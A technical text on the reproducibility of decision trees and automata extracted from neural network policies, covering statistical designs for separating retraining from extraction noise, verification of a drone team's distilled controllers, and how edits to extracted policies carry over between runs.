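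The tree also isn't enough to identify the network it came from. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) formalizes this as the problem of deciding whether more than one network satisfies all the rules in a given set. At least 82 networks satisfy the rules of a tree that reproduces the taxi's actions in the reachable states.

This argument requires the extractor to receive only actions and to stay inside $R$. VIPER can violate both conditions, because its sample weights depend on more than the teacher's actions and its trees can reach states where the teachers disagree. TREPAN can also generate inputs outside $R$.

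An extractor that reads hidden states can detect differences even between networks that always choose the same action. For example, one network might use three clusters of hidden vectors for a situation that another represents with five. If both extracted automata are complete and match their networks exactly, minimisation removes this difference, so comparing internal structure requires the automata from before minimisation.

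Two automata can still differ after minimisation for three reasons: the teachers behave differently on some input, at least one extraction contains an error, or missing transitions allowed the algorithm to merge states in different ways.

### How an automaton forms during training

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe extracted automata from a recurrent network throughout training. The task was streaming parity, in which the network reads 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s is even or odd. A two-state automaton can do this for strings of any length. The network had 100 hidden units and learned from all strings of up to ten symbols.

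After each pass through the data, every training string supplied one state, defined by the network's hidden vector after reading it. The researchers merged two states if their vectors were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of all the vectors. The extracted automaton went through these stages:

| Stage of training | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|
| start | few states with random outputs |
| while fitting the training strings | expands into a complete tree, with a separate state for each string |
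| when the training loss reaches zero | states begin to merge |
| after enough mergers | a finite automaton that handles strings of any length |

A complete tree for strings of up to ten symbols has 2,047 states, including one for the empty string. It gives "1" and "100" separate states, although they require the same output now and after any continuation. It has no transitions for an eleventh symbol. Networks that stayed at this stage, because they had large initial weights or too little data, fitted the training strings but did no better than chance on strings of length 100. Once enough states had merged, every transition led to an existing state, and the network was accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

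The researchers explain the mergers by continuity. Suppose two strings require the same future outputs, their hidden vectors are close together, and the network is already right about one of them. Moving the other vector closer then tends to correct its outputs as well. In their simplified model, such a pair merges if

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and $C$ is a constant. $G$ is less than 1 and reflects the size of the initial weights. With $G = 0.5$, each additional symbol in $m$ doubles the right-hand side, so pairs of long strings merge more easily than pairs that include a short one.

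All 103,460 pairs of states that merged in the experiment agreed on every possible future output. Many other equivalent pairs stayed separate, so the automaton had far more than two states before minimisation reduced it to two. An automaton extracted from a network trained with another seed could have different redundant states and still reduce to the same machine.

Minimisation can also hide whether the network has generalised. The earlier tree has no transitions out of its last level. An algorithm that can fill in these missing transitions in any way could reduce the tree to the two-state parity machine, which agrees with every recorded output. The experimenter would then conclude that the network had learned parity when it was still guessing on longer strings. Extraction that uses only the network's outputs on strings of up to ten symbols has the same weakness, and only longer test strings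 would reveal the problem.

### Separating the two sources

An experimenter needs a nested design, with several teachers and several extractions from each, to separate variation between teachers from variation in extraction. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list a "consistency" criterion, which compares predictions across training sessions. With only one extraction per teacher, a low score on this criterion could come from either source.

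For a numerical property such as the number of leaves, the model for extraction $j$ from teacher $i$ is

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + T_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $T_i$ is the effect of the teacher, with variance $\sigma_T^2$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the effect of the extraction, with variance $\sigma_E^2$. Half the mean squared difference between two trees from the same teacher estimates $\sigma_E^2$. For two trees from different teachers, it estimates $\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2$.

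Here is an invented example with three teachers:

| Teacher | Leaves in three extracted trees | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 10, 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 13, 14, 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

Half the mean squared difference is 1 within teachers and 4.67 between them, so the estimate of $\sigma_T^2$ is 3.67. Differences between teachers therefore account for 79% of the total variance.

Three teachers are too few for a reliable answer, however. The variance of the three means is 4, but if the means are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from about 1 to 158. With 20 teachers and the same estimate, it would run from 2.3 to 8.5. Adding extractions from the same three teachers would barely narrow the interval.

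For whole trees, the experimenter can compare the average path distance between trees extracted from the same teacher with the average between trees from different teachers. Path distances don't add up like variances, so this comparison can show that retraining matters but not exactly how much of the variation it causes. Huang and colleagues use a similar baseline for hidden dynamics, comparing samples from one network with each other before they interpret distances between networks.

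The choice of states also affects the split. If each tree is trained on its own teacher's episodes, differences in which states the teachers visit count as variation between teachers. Using one common set of states removes this effect, but for policies like the Humanoid agents, most of those states would be unlike those a given teacher visits.

*Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial template from ordinary classification. On five data sets, the study measured how well explanations agreed across models of the same kind trained on different subsamples, and separately across three kinds of model. Agreement within one kind tended to rise with sample size on three data sets, but only one of these correlations was significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. Even the within-kind comparison includes the effect of retraining, because each subsample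 was used to train a new model. To isolate the effect of extraction for a policy, the experimenter would have to save each trained network and repeat only the extraction.

A nested design, which repeats the extraction on each of several trained networks, can also test a single structural feature. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) recommends several independent training runs to separate robust features of a mechanism from accidents of one run. Repeating the extraction also checks the extractor. If the root tests angular velocity in all ten trees from one CartPole teacher and cart velocity in all ten from another, the difference comes from the networks or the states they visit. If each variable appears at the root in about half the trees from every teacher, the cause is a near-tied split, and the same variation would appear without retraining.

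## Reading and comparing extracted policies

Repeating the extraction on several networks takes time, and someone reading an extracted policy often has only one tree. The conclusions they can draw from it depend on whether the tree will control the agent or only describe the network that does.

### Replacing the teacher or explaining it

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker distinguish between using a tree to replace the teacher and using it to explain something about the teacher. When the tree replaces the teacher, its path from root to leaf explains how each decision is made, even if chance partly determined the tree's structure. An explanation of the teacher, however, has to be reproducible.

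In one of their examples, the extracted tree replaces the original model. They trained a random forest on 836 patients' answers to an 88-question screening tool for severe depression, then extracted a tree that uses at most five questions per patient. The tree's predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time. In 100 extractions with up to 500,000 generated examples per split, the same structure appeared 86 times. The other 14 runs would have given a clinic a different questionnaire. But once a clinic uses one of these questionnaires, the patient's answers to it do determine the result.

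In another example, they extract a tree from a forest that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, so that people can examine it for racial bias. Because the tree is used as evidence about the forest, a test on race that appeared in only some runs would be poor evidence.

Their claim about replacement is correct, but a path can contain tests that the action does not depend on. In the earlier CartPole tree with angular velocity at the root, a pole at angle −0.1 with angular velocity −0.3 follows a path that tests both variables. But the tree pushes left at that angle whatever the angular velocity is, so the angle alone determines the action.

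Such unnecessary tests are common. McTavish and colleagues deleted half of all feature values at random and counted how many cases CART trees of depth 3 could still classify. On four data sets, they could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases by using the tree's logic as a whole as by following the path from the root. A robot that follows the path could likewise stall when a sensor reading is missing, even if the reading would not change its action.

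The reproducibility requirement faces a different objection because several trees can correctly describe the same function. If a procedure returned each of the two equivalent CartPole trees half the time, it would be structurally unstable, but both trees would describe the teacher's actions correctly.

This objection rules out requiring the whole tree to repeat, but it doesn't justify reporting something that only one of the trees has, such as angular velocity at the root. Instead, each claim about the teacher should have to repeat. For example, "the policy pushes left whenever the angle is below −0.04" meets this requirement because it is true of both trees.

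Reproducibility also doesn't guarantee fidelity. K-means can return the same wrong automaton every time, and the trees that Ding and colleagues trained resembled each other more than they resembled their source. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) separates stability from fidelity for another kind of surrogate, a linear model whose coefficients give the direction of each feature's effect. The fit was only moderate for airfoil noise, concrete strength and California house prices. Across 20 replications per data set, the coefficients were stable for the first two, but those for house prices were the least stable of any data set.

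### What a reader can claim from one tree

The table sorts five claims that a reader might make about the teacher:

| Claim about the teacher | Does high fidelity support it? | Could a rerun overturn it? |
|---|---|---|
| it takes this action in this region | yes, if enough tested states fall in the region | seldom, except near thresholds and in rarely visited regions |
| it uses these variables | weakly | yes, if another variable carries nearly the same information |
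| it checks this variable first | no | yes, even if the new tree computes the same function |
| this variable matters most to it | only for measures based on outputs | yes, and for measures based on splits even if the function is the same |
| it acted for this reason | only if it takes the same action wherever the reason applies | yes, though some reasons survive a change of structure |

Overall fidelity is an average, so it can be high even if the tree usually gives the wrong action at one leaf. *ReasonX* (2026) measures confidence in a leaf's rule by the fidelity at that leaf, which is the estimated probability that the black box makes the same prediction there. A reader who doubts the rule can also check it by sampling new states from the leaf's region and querying the teacher for its actions, without extracting another tree.

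**The variables used.** A faithful tree shows that its variables are enough to imitate the teacher on the tested states. The teacher may still use a different variable that is correlated with one of them. A variable's absence from the tree is only weak evidence that the teacher ignores it, since the variable may matter only in rare states or in splits below the tree's depth limit. The reader can change one variable in the teacher's input and see whether the action changes, but if the variables are correlated, this creates states that the agent would never visit.

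**The order of tests.** A feedforward network processes all its inputs together, so the order of tests in an extracted tree does not reflect an order in the network. The order matters if the tree is used as the controller, because it determines which sensor the program reads first.

A variable's Gini importance can differ between trees that compute the same function. McTavish and colleagues showed this with a function that outputs 1 only if ten yes-or-no variables are all 1, adding two irrelevant variables to the data. They grew three trees greedily with different random seeds. All three computed the same function, but the importance scores varied widely between them, and some of the ten necessary variables scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones. Permutation importance avoids this problem. It measures how much the error rises when one variable's values are shuffled across the data, which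 depends only on the tree's outputs, so equivalent trees get the same scores. However, two separate extractions are rarely equivalent, so their permutation importances can still differ.

Averaging importance over many trees also gives extra weight to functions that many trees can express. In a synthetic example by McTavish and colleagues, one variable determined the outcome apart from noise. Counting each function once, instead of each tree, reduced the distance between the estimated distribution of that variable's importance and the true value from 0.232 to 0.182.

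**The reason for an action.** Marques-Silva and Ignatiev work with minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of conditions that guarantee the action but would no longer do so if any condition were dropped. Their algorithm starts with all the values in a state and removes them one at a time, putting a value back if its removal makes a path to a different action possible. For the pole at −0.1, it can remove angular velocity but not the angle, so the reason is the angle alone. Both equivalent CartPole trees give this result, although their paths differ.

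Together, these reasons make up the Blake canonical form, so equivalent trees share them. But one state can have several such reasons. For example, if a function outputs 1 only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, then in the state where both are 0, $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$ are each a complete reason for the output. Two runs of the program can therefore report different reasons for the same function and state unless they remove the values in the same order.

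These reasons also depend on what the tree does in states the agent never visits. Suppose a rerun returns a CartPole tree that differs from the others only in pushing right when the pole leans left beyond −0.04 but is swinging right faster than 3 radians per second. If no recorded episode contains such a state, the new tree matches the old ones on all the data. But the angle alone no longer guarantees a push to the left, so the reason for the action at −0.1 now includes angular velocity.

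### A verified controller for a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses extracted trees to check the safety of a team of drones. Five drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and exchange messages from a vocabulary of 128 codes. The neural networks controlling the drones complete the task in 73.8% of episodes.

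For each drone, Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and fitted a CART tree of depth 15 with about 1,800 internal nodes. Fidelity was 97.9% on 20,000 new pairs, with a spread of 1.2 points. Most of the 50 input features were hand-designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Fidelity was 78.2% with the raw observations alone.

One paper offers the most frequent split features of its decision tree as an "interpretable audit trail for controller behavior". The distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the splits, the number of drones within communication range for 12%, and the distance to the boundary for 9%.

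These shares are weak evidence about the networks. They count every split equally, although the root split applies to every state and a split near the bottom applies to very few. They can also differ between trees that compute the same function. In the earlier pair of equivalent trees for an agent with four moves, $x_2$ is used in two of the three splits in one tree and only one in the other.

All experiments used five random seeds, but the only structural comparison across seeds is the number of features each tree used, which ranged from 32 to 38. A tree that uses 32 of the 50 features and one that uses 38 could share as few as 20. Farooq and Iqbal do not compare the tests, the paths or the split shares between seeds, and they do not say whether they trained a new network for each seed. The split shares might be fairly repeatable, since they average over 1,800 splits, but the published results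 do not show whether they are.

Individual rules are probably less repeatable. With 100,000 examples and about 1,801 leaves, each leaf receives 56 examples on average, so the splits just above the leaves are based on little data. The 20,000 test pairs provide about 11 per leaf. Even if the network agreed with the tree on all 11, the true disagreement rate at that leaf could be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level.

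Since nobody can read a tree of 1,800 nodes, Farooq and Iqbal recommend tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely, which gives subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker point out that explanations of individual predictions usually come from the bottom of a tree, where the structure varies most. An auditor would therefore need to see one of these collision subtrees recur in other extractions before treating it as the network's own rule for avoiding collisions.

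### What the proof covers

Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a Markov chain for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in such a chain. They checked 18 properties, such as that the drones collide in at most 1% of episodes. The model satisfied 16, including all five safety properties, and its collision probability was 0.3%. It failed the properties for capturing all the targets in time (43.8%, with a threshold of 50%) and for dividing up roles (68.8%, with a threshold of 75%).

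The model differs from the networks in three ways, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge:

- A tree chooses the actions, and it disagrees with the network on about 2% of the test pairs.
- At each leaf, the model sometimes replaces the tree's action with a random one, depending on how often the leaf was right on held-out data.
- The model checks two drones at a time and represents the others by probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes.

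The result therefore describes a probabilistic approximation of the trees, not the networks. Even if the trees controlled the drones, it would not be an exact guarantee, because of the random actions and the estimated behaviour of the other drones.

One of Farooq and Iqbal's error estimates also contradicts their text. For a team of seven drones, they allow an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total, yet they describe the collision probability in this worst case as still well below 1%.

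A correct proof about one extracted tree still holds if another extraction returns a different tree, but the new tree needs its own proof. For five drones, the whole verification took 52 minutes, so repeating it for several trees is feasible.

The proof doesn't automatically apply to the network, because the network and the tree are different functions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity measured on data from functional equivalence, where the surrogate and the teacher give the same output on every input in the domain. If a tree and a network chose the same action in every state that the agent can reach, anything proved about the tree's behaviour would also hold for the network. High fidelity on a sample doesn't guarantee such agreement.

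Farooq and Iqbal give a bound for this weaker case. Let $\hat p$ be the probability of an unsafe event under the tree, $\varepsilon$ the rate of disagreement, and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. If the network and the tree agree at every step, the episode goes the same way under both. The probability of at least one disagreement is at most $H\varepsilon$, so the network's probability of the unsafe event satisfies

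$$p_\theta \leq \hat p + H\varepsilon.$$

With $\hat p = 0.003$, $H = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.021$, the bound is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to guarantee a collision probability below 1%, the disagreement rate would have to be below 0.0035%, or about one step in 29,000. The requirement would be stricter with five drones choosing separately at every step.

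The bound is pessimistic because it treats every disagreement as disastrous, but even small disagreements can have large effects. *ORCAID* (2026), a study of rule-based surrogates for policies with continuous actions, finds that a closer fit on test data does not always bring a higher reward, because small deviations compound into different trajectories.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 simulated episodes. Their comparison covers six of the 18 properties, including three of the five safety properties:

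| Property | Verified model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| leaving the grid | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| safe separation throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| at least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| all targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The networks were slightly safer than the model on all three safety properties. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the simulation and would be just as strong without the extracted tree. The tree adds a model that other people can check and an independent calculation that gives similar numbers.

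The calculated behaviour may also be more stable than the structure. When Farooq and Iqbal raised the depth limit from 15 to 20, the trees grew from about 1,800 internal nodes to 4,200, but the model still satisfied 16 properties. A direct test would repeat the extraction from the same networks and verify each set of trees. If a property held for only some sets, the verdict would depend on which trees the first run returned.

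### Measuring interpretability by time and memory

The 1,800-node trees are too large to read in full. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of a policy's readability that need no human subjects. The first is the time a computer takes to choose one action, which stands in for the effort of working through a single decision. The second is the policy's size in bytes, which stands in for the effort of reading all of it.

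Both numbers depend heavily on the software, so Kohler and colleagues first rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that performs one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same scores even when their sizes were very different. After the rewrite, trees did better than neural networks on time, but a compact network could do better than a tree on size. This fits the common view that a deep tree is easy to follow for one decision but hard to understand as a whole.

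Neither measure captures repeatability. The two trees for the agent with four moves have different roots, but they would score about the same because they have the same number of nodes and run two tests for every decision. The two equivalent CartPole trees could get different times, since one always runs two tests and the other runs one to three. Trees that behave identically can therefore differ in time or size, and trees with equal scores can have entirely different tests.

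On the classic control tasks, Kohler and colleagues ran each imitation algorithm 50 times per setting, using networks that other people had already trained. They report reward, time and size, and for the final comparison they kept the policy with the highest reward in each class. They could have measured structural stability with no further training by comparing the tests in the repeated trees from one network.

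### Comparing two policies

Suppose an engineer changes the reward function of a CartPole controller, retrains it, and extracts one tree from the old network and one from the new. The old tree has angular velocity at the root and the new one has cart velocity. In the earlier example of a near-tied split, two samples of 1,000 states from the same network gave different roots 42% of the time, so one tree from each network can't show that retraining caused the different root. The engineer could also miss a real difference if both extractions happened to return the same root.

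The remedy is the nested design, with several extractions from each network. For any distance between trees, such as the path distance, the comparison is

$$T = \text{mean distance between networks} - \text{mean distance within networks}.$$

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a $T$ this large. If the network made no difference, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary, and any other division of the trees into two equal groups would have been just as likely. The engineer therefore computes $T$ for every possible division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a $T$ at least as large as the one observed.

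Ten trees, five from each network, can form a first group of five in $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ ways. Swapping the names of the two groups doesn't change $T$, so there are 126 distinct groupings, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. Smaller experiments have less room:

| Trees per network | Distinct groupings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
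| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

With three trees each, even a perfect separation can't reach the usual 5% level.

As an illustration with invented results, let the distance be 0 if two trees have the same root variable and 1 if they don't. Every root is either angular velocity or cart velocity. There are 25 pairs of trees from different networks and 20 pairs from the same network. Three possible outcomes are:

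| Old trees with angular velocity at the root | New trees with angular velocity at the root | Mean between | Mean within | $T$ | Groupings with $T$ at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.048 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 26 | 0.21 |

In the last row, two trees picked at random, one from each network, have different roots 68% of the time. An engineer who extracted only one tree per network would probably have reported a change in strategy, although the ten trees together provide little evidence of one. The high p-value doesn't show that the networks are the same either, since a test with five trees per network can easily miss a moderate difference.

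The ten extractions must be independent, so each needs its own sample of episodes. Both networks need the same settings and sample sizes. If CART is instead refitted to a single log per network with a fixed tie-breaking rule, the mean distance within networks is zero, and any difference between the two trees gives a p-value of 0.008. An ordinary t-test on the 45 distances would also be misleading, because each tree appears in nine of them.

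A small p-value shows that these two networks tend to produce different trees. The networks may still choose the same action in every state and differ only in which states they visit. The engineer can check this by picking out states where the trees' actions differ and comparing the two networks' actions in those states.

The engineer needs more than two networks to attribute a change in the trees to the new reward function, because retraining with the old reward could also have changed them. The test must then regroup whole networks rather than individual trees. Five networks per reward function again give 126 groupings, whereas the original two networks would still give only one, even with a hundred trees extracted from each.

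## Editing an extracted policy

If a tree pushes the cart the wrong way in some situation, a designer can change one leaf and leave the rest alone. This is much harder to do with a network's weights, and it is part of the appeal of extracted policies. Whether instability gets in the way depends on what the edit is for:

- The edited tree or automaton may control the agent itself.
- Engineers may use the edit as an instruction for retraining the network.
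- The designer may want the edit to carry over to a model that someone extracts later.

Instability matters little when the extracted model itself controls the agent. The tree's tests determine the actions even if those tests were chosen by chance, so changing a leaf changes the action in every state that reaches it. *Kintsugi* (2026) describes the same property in a rule-based agent for household tasks, where editing a rule changes the agent's behaviour deterministically because no hidden parameters change with it.

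An edit to an extracted tree is hard to preserve when the network is retrained and a new tree is extracted. The network has no tree nodes to edit, and the new tree may have no node that matches the edited one.

### A leaf that disappears

In the earlier CartPole tree with angular velocity at the root, a pole that leans right but is already swinging left still gets a push to the right, which speeds up the swing. Suppose a designer worries that the pole will overshoot and changes that leaf:

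```
angular velocity ≤ 0 ?
├─ yes: pole angle ≤ 0.04 ?
│       ├─ yes: push left
│       └─ no:  push left   (before the edit: push right)
└─ no:  pole angle ≤ −0.04 ?
        ├─ yes: push left
        └─ no:  push right
```

A month later, someone repeats the extraction from the same network and gets the equivalent tree, which tests the angle first and tests angular velocity only when the pole is nearly upright.

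The designer edited the leaf reached by the answers "yes, no". In the new tree, the first "yes" leads straight to a leaf for poles that lean left. The closest match is the leaf that pushes right whenever the angle is above 0.04. But that leaf also covers poles that are still falling to the right, and pushing left would make them fall faster. To reproduce the edit, the designer has to split this leaf with a new test on angular velocity.

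The two trees chose the same action in every state before the edit. An edit that refers to a node can therefore have different effects on two trees even when behavioural stability is perfect.

### Edits as conditions

The designer can avoid the problem by writing down which states the edit applies to and which action it requires. Here the rule is "if the angle is above 0.04 and the angular velocity is at most 0, push left". For a set of states $C$, an action $a$ and any extracted model $M$, the edited policy is

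$$M'(s) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } s \in C, \\ M(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This rule works on top of either tree and would also work on top of the network. The designer can count how many recorded states fall in $C$ before deciding whether to make the change.

Engineers can also use a condition to retrain the network. They can sample states from $C$, label them with $a$, keep the teacher's labels everywhere else, and train the network on the result. A purely structural instruction, such as "check the angle before the swing", would have no effect, because the trees before and after the change assign the same action to every state. To check whether the retraining worked, the engineers should query the network in states from $C$. Extracting a new tree and looking for the edited leaf could mislead them, because the leaf might be missing even if the network had learned the change.

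Restating the edit as a condition doesn't remove all the effects of chance. The threshold of 0.04 came from one extraction, and another run might have given 0.05. The choice of variable could also be due to chance. In the earlier example of a near-tied split, the root could easily have tested cart velocity instead of angular velocity. A designer who then copied the path into the condition would have written a rule about the cart's motion when the concern was the pole's swing. The condition should therefore express the designer's intention and not just repeat the tests on the path.

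Retraining can also fail to fully enforce a precisely stated rule. If $C$ contains very few of the training states, the network may fit the other labels but not the new ones. A tree with a limited number of leaves may do the same. Checking the rule before running the model guarantees the new action, but adds another rule to maintain.

### One change in several places

A single intended change can require many edits, even in one tree, because branches never rejoin and shared logic has to be repeated on every branch that uses it. Ding and colleagues show this with the LunarLander heuristic, which first computes two intermediate numbers, "angle-to-do" and "hover-to-do". These measure roughly how far the spacecraft needs to turn and how hard it needs to brake. A block of tests then uses them to choose an engine. When Ding and colleagues write the heuristic as a tree, this block appears on several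 branches, and so does one of the blocks that compute the intermediate numbers.

Suppose the block that chooses the engine appears on four branches, and a designer wants the main engine to fire a little earlier. The designer has to change four thresholds in the tree, compared with one in the heuristic's code. If the designer misses one, the spacecraft will brake earlier in most situations but at the original time in the rest, and the mistake could be hard to spot in test flights.

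The copies in the heuristic's tree are identical, so a text search would find them. In an extracted tree, CART fits each branch to different states, so the copies may have different thresholds or even different variables, and the designer has to recognise that they do the same job. The number of copies can also change between extractions.

Cascading trees store the decision block only once, so one edit would be enough. However, each training run learns its own intermediate features, and a threshold on the first feature in one run may have no counterpart in another. Storing the block once therefore doesn't make the edit easier to transfer between runs.

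### Two histories in one state

Automata have the opposite problem, because one edit can change more than the designer intended. In the earlier three-state CartPole machine, minimisation merges states B and C. The machine is in B after it observes the pole leaning right, and in C after it observes an upright pole and selects a push to the right.

Suppose the pole leaned left, came upright, and is still upright at the next observation. The machine moves from C to A and pushes left. A designer who would rather keep pushing right can redirect this transition so that an upright observation leaves the machine in C. In the minimised machine, the same change applies to the merged state:

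| Observations | Action before the edit | After editing the three-state machine | After editing the minimised machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, upright, upright | push left | push right | push right |
| right, upright | push left | push left | push right |

The second row shows an unwanted side effect. When a pole that leaned right reaches upright, it is swinging left, and the edited machine pushes right, which makes it swing faster.

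The designer can prevent this by splitting the merged state before the edit, with one copy for arrivals on an upright observation and another for arrivals on a right-leaning one. The designer can also write the edit as a condition on the recent observations, in this case to push right after observing left, upright, upright. This condition still applies after a new extraction, but a redirected transition may not, because gaps in the transition table can lead the next run to merge different states.

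Danesh and colleagues met this difficulty with functional pruning, which is in effect a systematic series of edits. They prune only unminimised machines, and say it is unclear how to do the same after minimisation has merged the decision points. In MsPacman, pruning removed all 34 decision points from one machine, and the score rose from 3,060 to 3,080. In LunarLander, pruning lowered the score of each of the two machines by about 8 points. They kept an edit only if it passed a test in the game, which is a better safeguard than reading the diagram.

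### Fidelity after an edit

An edit changes the agent's actions and therefore which states it visits next. Fidelity measured before the edit is thus weak evidence about the edited policy.

The CartPole edit is an example. If the original tree had a fidelity of 98%, and 3% of the recorded states reached the leaf that the designer changed, the edited tree still has a fidelity of at least 95% on the recorded states, so the change looks minor. But the two trees behave differently when the pole leans right at 0.06 radians. The original tree keeps pushing right until the pole is nearly upright. The edited tree pushes right only until the pole starts to swing left, then pushes left and stops the swing. The pole stays tilted to the right, and the cart has to keep accelerating to the right to stay under it, until the cart runs off the track. During this time, the tree uses the edited leaf on about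 half of its steps. If the teacher would push right there, fidelity on the states that the edited tree visits is only about 50%.

The edit is meant to make the policy disagree with the teacher inside $C$, so the useful checks are the edited policy's reward and its agreement with the teacher outside $C$, both measured on new episodes. Any safety proof for the original tree also has to be repeated for the edited tree.

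Running both versions from the same starting states makes the comparison more sensitive. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) does this for a robot policy, although it edits the network's weights directly, without an extracted model. On 128 starts not used in the editing, the edit raised the number of successes from 27 to 106, fixing 81 episodes and breaking 2. Counting broken episodes is especially helpful when editing a tree, because average reward can rise while some starts get worse.

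Changes that look sensible often fail such tests. In *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), language models repeatedly edit the source code of control policies, and an edit succeeds if it beats the best validation score so far. On tasks that mainly require tuning, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded with 26% of its structural edits and 21% of its numerical ones, while GPT-5.5 succeeded with 38% and 61%, respectively. These rates don't transfer directly to extracted trees, because each success raises the score that later edits must beat and because these policies were not extracted from a network.

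### Experiments with edited policies

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) extracted trees from networks trained on Atari games and reported edits to the trees for three games. Their method, INTERPRETER, collects data with a loop like VIPER's, allows tests on the difference between two variables, and turns the best tree into a Python program.

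In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine. The manual describes rescuing divers as the goal, but the agent gets its reward for killing enemies, so both the network and the tree neglect the divers. The researchers added one rule at the top of a 32-node program that makes the agent go up if the first diver's horizontal coordinate is above 0. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This edit is already a condition on states and an action, and it doesn't refer to any node in the tree, so the same line could go at the top of a program from another run.

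The Pong edit is more fragile. The extracted program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests, although a player should watch the ball. The vertical positions of the opponent and the ball are 99.9% correlated in ordinary play. The researchers replaced the opponent's position with the ball's in that test and kept the threshold. The program then played as well as before, and its play no longer got worse in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

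The two variables are so highly correlated that testing either one is likely to work almost equally well. Another extraction might use the ball from the start, or use the opponent in three tests instead of one. The instruction "Replace the variable in the fifth test" would then be useless. Removing the opponent's position from the tree's inputs before every extraction would work for each new tree. In ordinary play, this should make the tree almost no worse, since the ball's position contains nearly the same information.

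For Tennis, no single program matched the network. The researchers extracted one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a test that picks between them by comparing the players' vertical positions. The combined program scored higher than single programs with 32 or 64 nodes. Because the added test depends only on the state of the game, either program could be extracted again without changing the test.

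Kohler and colleagues ran INTERPRETER three to five times in most experiments, but they don't report trying an edit on programs from different runs. Adding the Seaquest rule to each of those programs and counting the rescued divers would have been an easy first test. They also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate how easily they could correct four kinds of Pong policy. The practitioners rated the tree program highest, but they didn't have to make a correction. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people were asked to infer the actions of a MsPacman tree.

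In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) put edits back into a network without retraining it. They use a special architecture and round its weights to −6, 0 or 6 after training, so that each unit corresponds exactly to a logical rule and an edited rule can be turned back into weights. In their Door Corridor task, an agent has to open three doors and walk to a goal. Two variants also require the agent to use its "toggle" action, either from the cell in front of the goal or while standing on it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both variants. Agents using the edited rules, or the networks rebuilt from them, finished both in the minimum number of steps.

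Of 32 training runs on the original task, 26 learned to finish it, and 25 of these gave a usable logic program. The published edits modify one of those programs. They would be hard to apply to the other 24 because the rules use predicates that the network invented during training. One edited rule toggles if predicates 1 and 12 are true and predicate 3 is false, but predicate 12 may mean something else in another run, or not exist. Restating the rule in terms of the grid, such as "toggle when the goal is directly ahead", would specify the same behavior for every program, but someone would still have to translate it into each program's predicates.

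In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people without special training edit a policy while using it. Fifty participants played a cooking game with a computer teammate, ten in each of five conditions. In one condition, the participants could rewrite the teammate's decision tree after each round. The trees came directly from reinforcement learning, with no teacher network, and started with only two or three leaves.

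In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, participants who edited the tree scored higher than those who played with the same tree unedited, and they improved over four rounds. In a kitchen where players had to pass items across a barrier, editing brought no significant improvement, and scores fell after the first round and then recovered. A neural network teammate did significantly better than the edited trees in this kitchen, but not in the other. In each kitchen, everyone who edited a tree started from the same one, so the spread in their scores reflects differences between the people and their games and does not show how an edit would work on a different starting tree.

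## Making extraction repeatable

An edit to an extracted tree would carry over more easily if the next extraction returned the same tree. The quickest way to get the same tree is to reuse the log and the extraction seed, but anyone who records a new log may still get a different tree. Making the result depend less on the log and seed takes more work. An experimenter can collect enough data to determine each split reliably, pick a typical tree from a large collection, report all the near-optimal trees, or train a tree without a teacher.

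### Approximation trees

A teacher can label as many inputs as the experimenter wants, so more data can settle any near-tie that isn't exact. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker use this to build what they call approximation trees. At each node, the program follows these steps:

1. Generate artificial inputs that reach the node, and label them with the teacher's outputs.
2. Score every candidate split and find the best one.
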